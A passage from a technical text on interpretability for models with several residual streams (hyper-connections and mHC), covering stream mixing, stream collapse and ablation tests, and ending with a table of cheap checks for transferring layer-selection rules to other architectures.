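$$X_l = H_l X_{l-1} + r_l \, f_l(q_l^\top X_{l-1})$$

The weights $q_l$ set how much the layer reads from each stream, the weights $r_l$ set how much it writes to each, and the matrix $H_l$ mixes the streams. A more stable version, manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), keeps the entries of $H_l$ non-negative and makes every row and column sum to 1.

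Because each column of the mixing matrix adds up to 1, mixing doesn't change the sum of the streams, which changes only when a layer writes to it. A researcher can therefore treat the sum much like an ordinary residual stream. But the sum may miss information. For example, a feature with strength 1 in the first stream and −1 in the second disappears from the sum, although a layer that reads only the first stream can still use it.

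How much this matters depends on how trained models use their streams. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) found in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* that the streams often hardly mixed after an early stage, and that the signal and the interpretable features were concentrated in one dominant stream. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026) examined a 43-layer model and found modest mixing overall, strongest in layers 0 to 21 and nearly absent from layer 22 on.

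A researcher might probe only the dominant stream if there is one, but *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026), which adds the streams during fine-tuning, reports only limited evidence of a dominant stream. Switching off one stream's connections at a time showed that different streams mattered for different prompts. The two results need not conflict, because the models acquired their streams in different ways, but neither gives a general rule for choosing a stream.

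Two streams can have similar activations even if the model uses only one of them. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) therefore removes information from streams, then restores it in a controlled way to see which restoration brings the behaviour back. This is close to causal tracing, but it also varies which stream is restored.

Other designs let each layer attend to the outputs of earlier layers and weight them separately. Layer 15 can then use information that isn't in layer 14's output. Removing a feature from layer 14's output may have no effect because layer 15 still gets it directly from layer 6. To test for this, the researcher has to remove the feature from every earlier output that layer 15 can use.

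### Checking the choice before relying on it

The depth rule saves little compute for a probe, because a full sweep takes little to begin with. It is more useful for SAEs and long steering tests. For example, a researcher moving from layer 16 of a 32-layer model to a 64-layer model could test layers 20, 26, 32, 38 and 44 with a probe or a short steering trial, then train the SAE only at the best of them. If the best result is at layer 20 or 44, the range was too narrow.

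The method also makes an assumption about the architecture, which a small test can often rule out:

| New model | Assumption behind the method | Cheapest useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model of the same family | Layers correspond in proportion | Neighbour score for a few layers on texts from the task |
| Vision transformer | A late patch vector describes that patch | Plot vector lengths, then cover the highlighted patch |
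| Different normalisation | Early and late layers matter as much as before | Delete one early and one late layer |
| Mamba | The matrix to edit has a counterpart | Edit a few dozen facts at several depths |
| Diffusion model | The same layers are dispensable at every step | Skip the whole group at an early and a late denoising step |
| Looped model | A layer number identifies one computation | Decode each block in two repetitions with both lenses |
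| Several streams | One vector contains what the next layer reads | Remove one stream at a time on prompts from the task |
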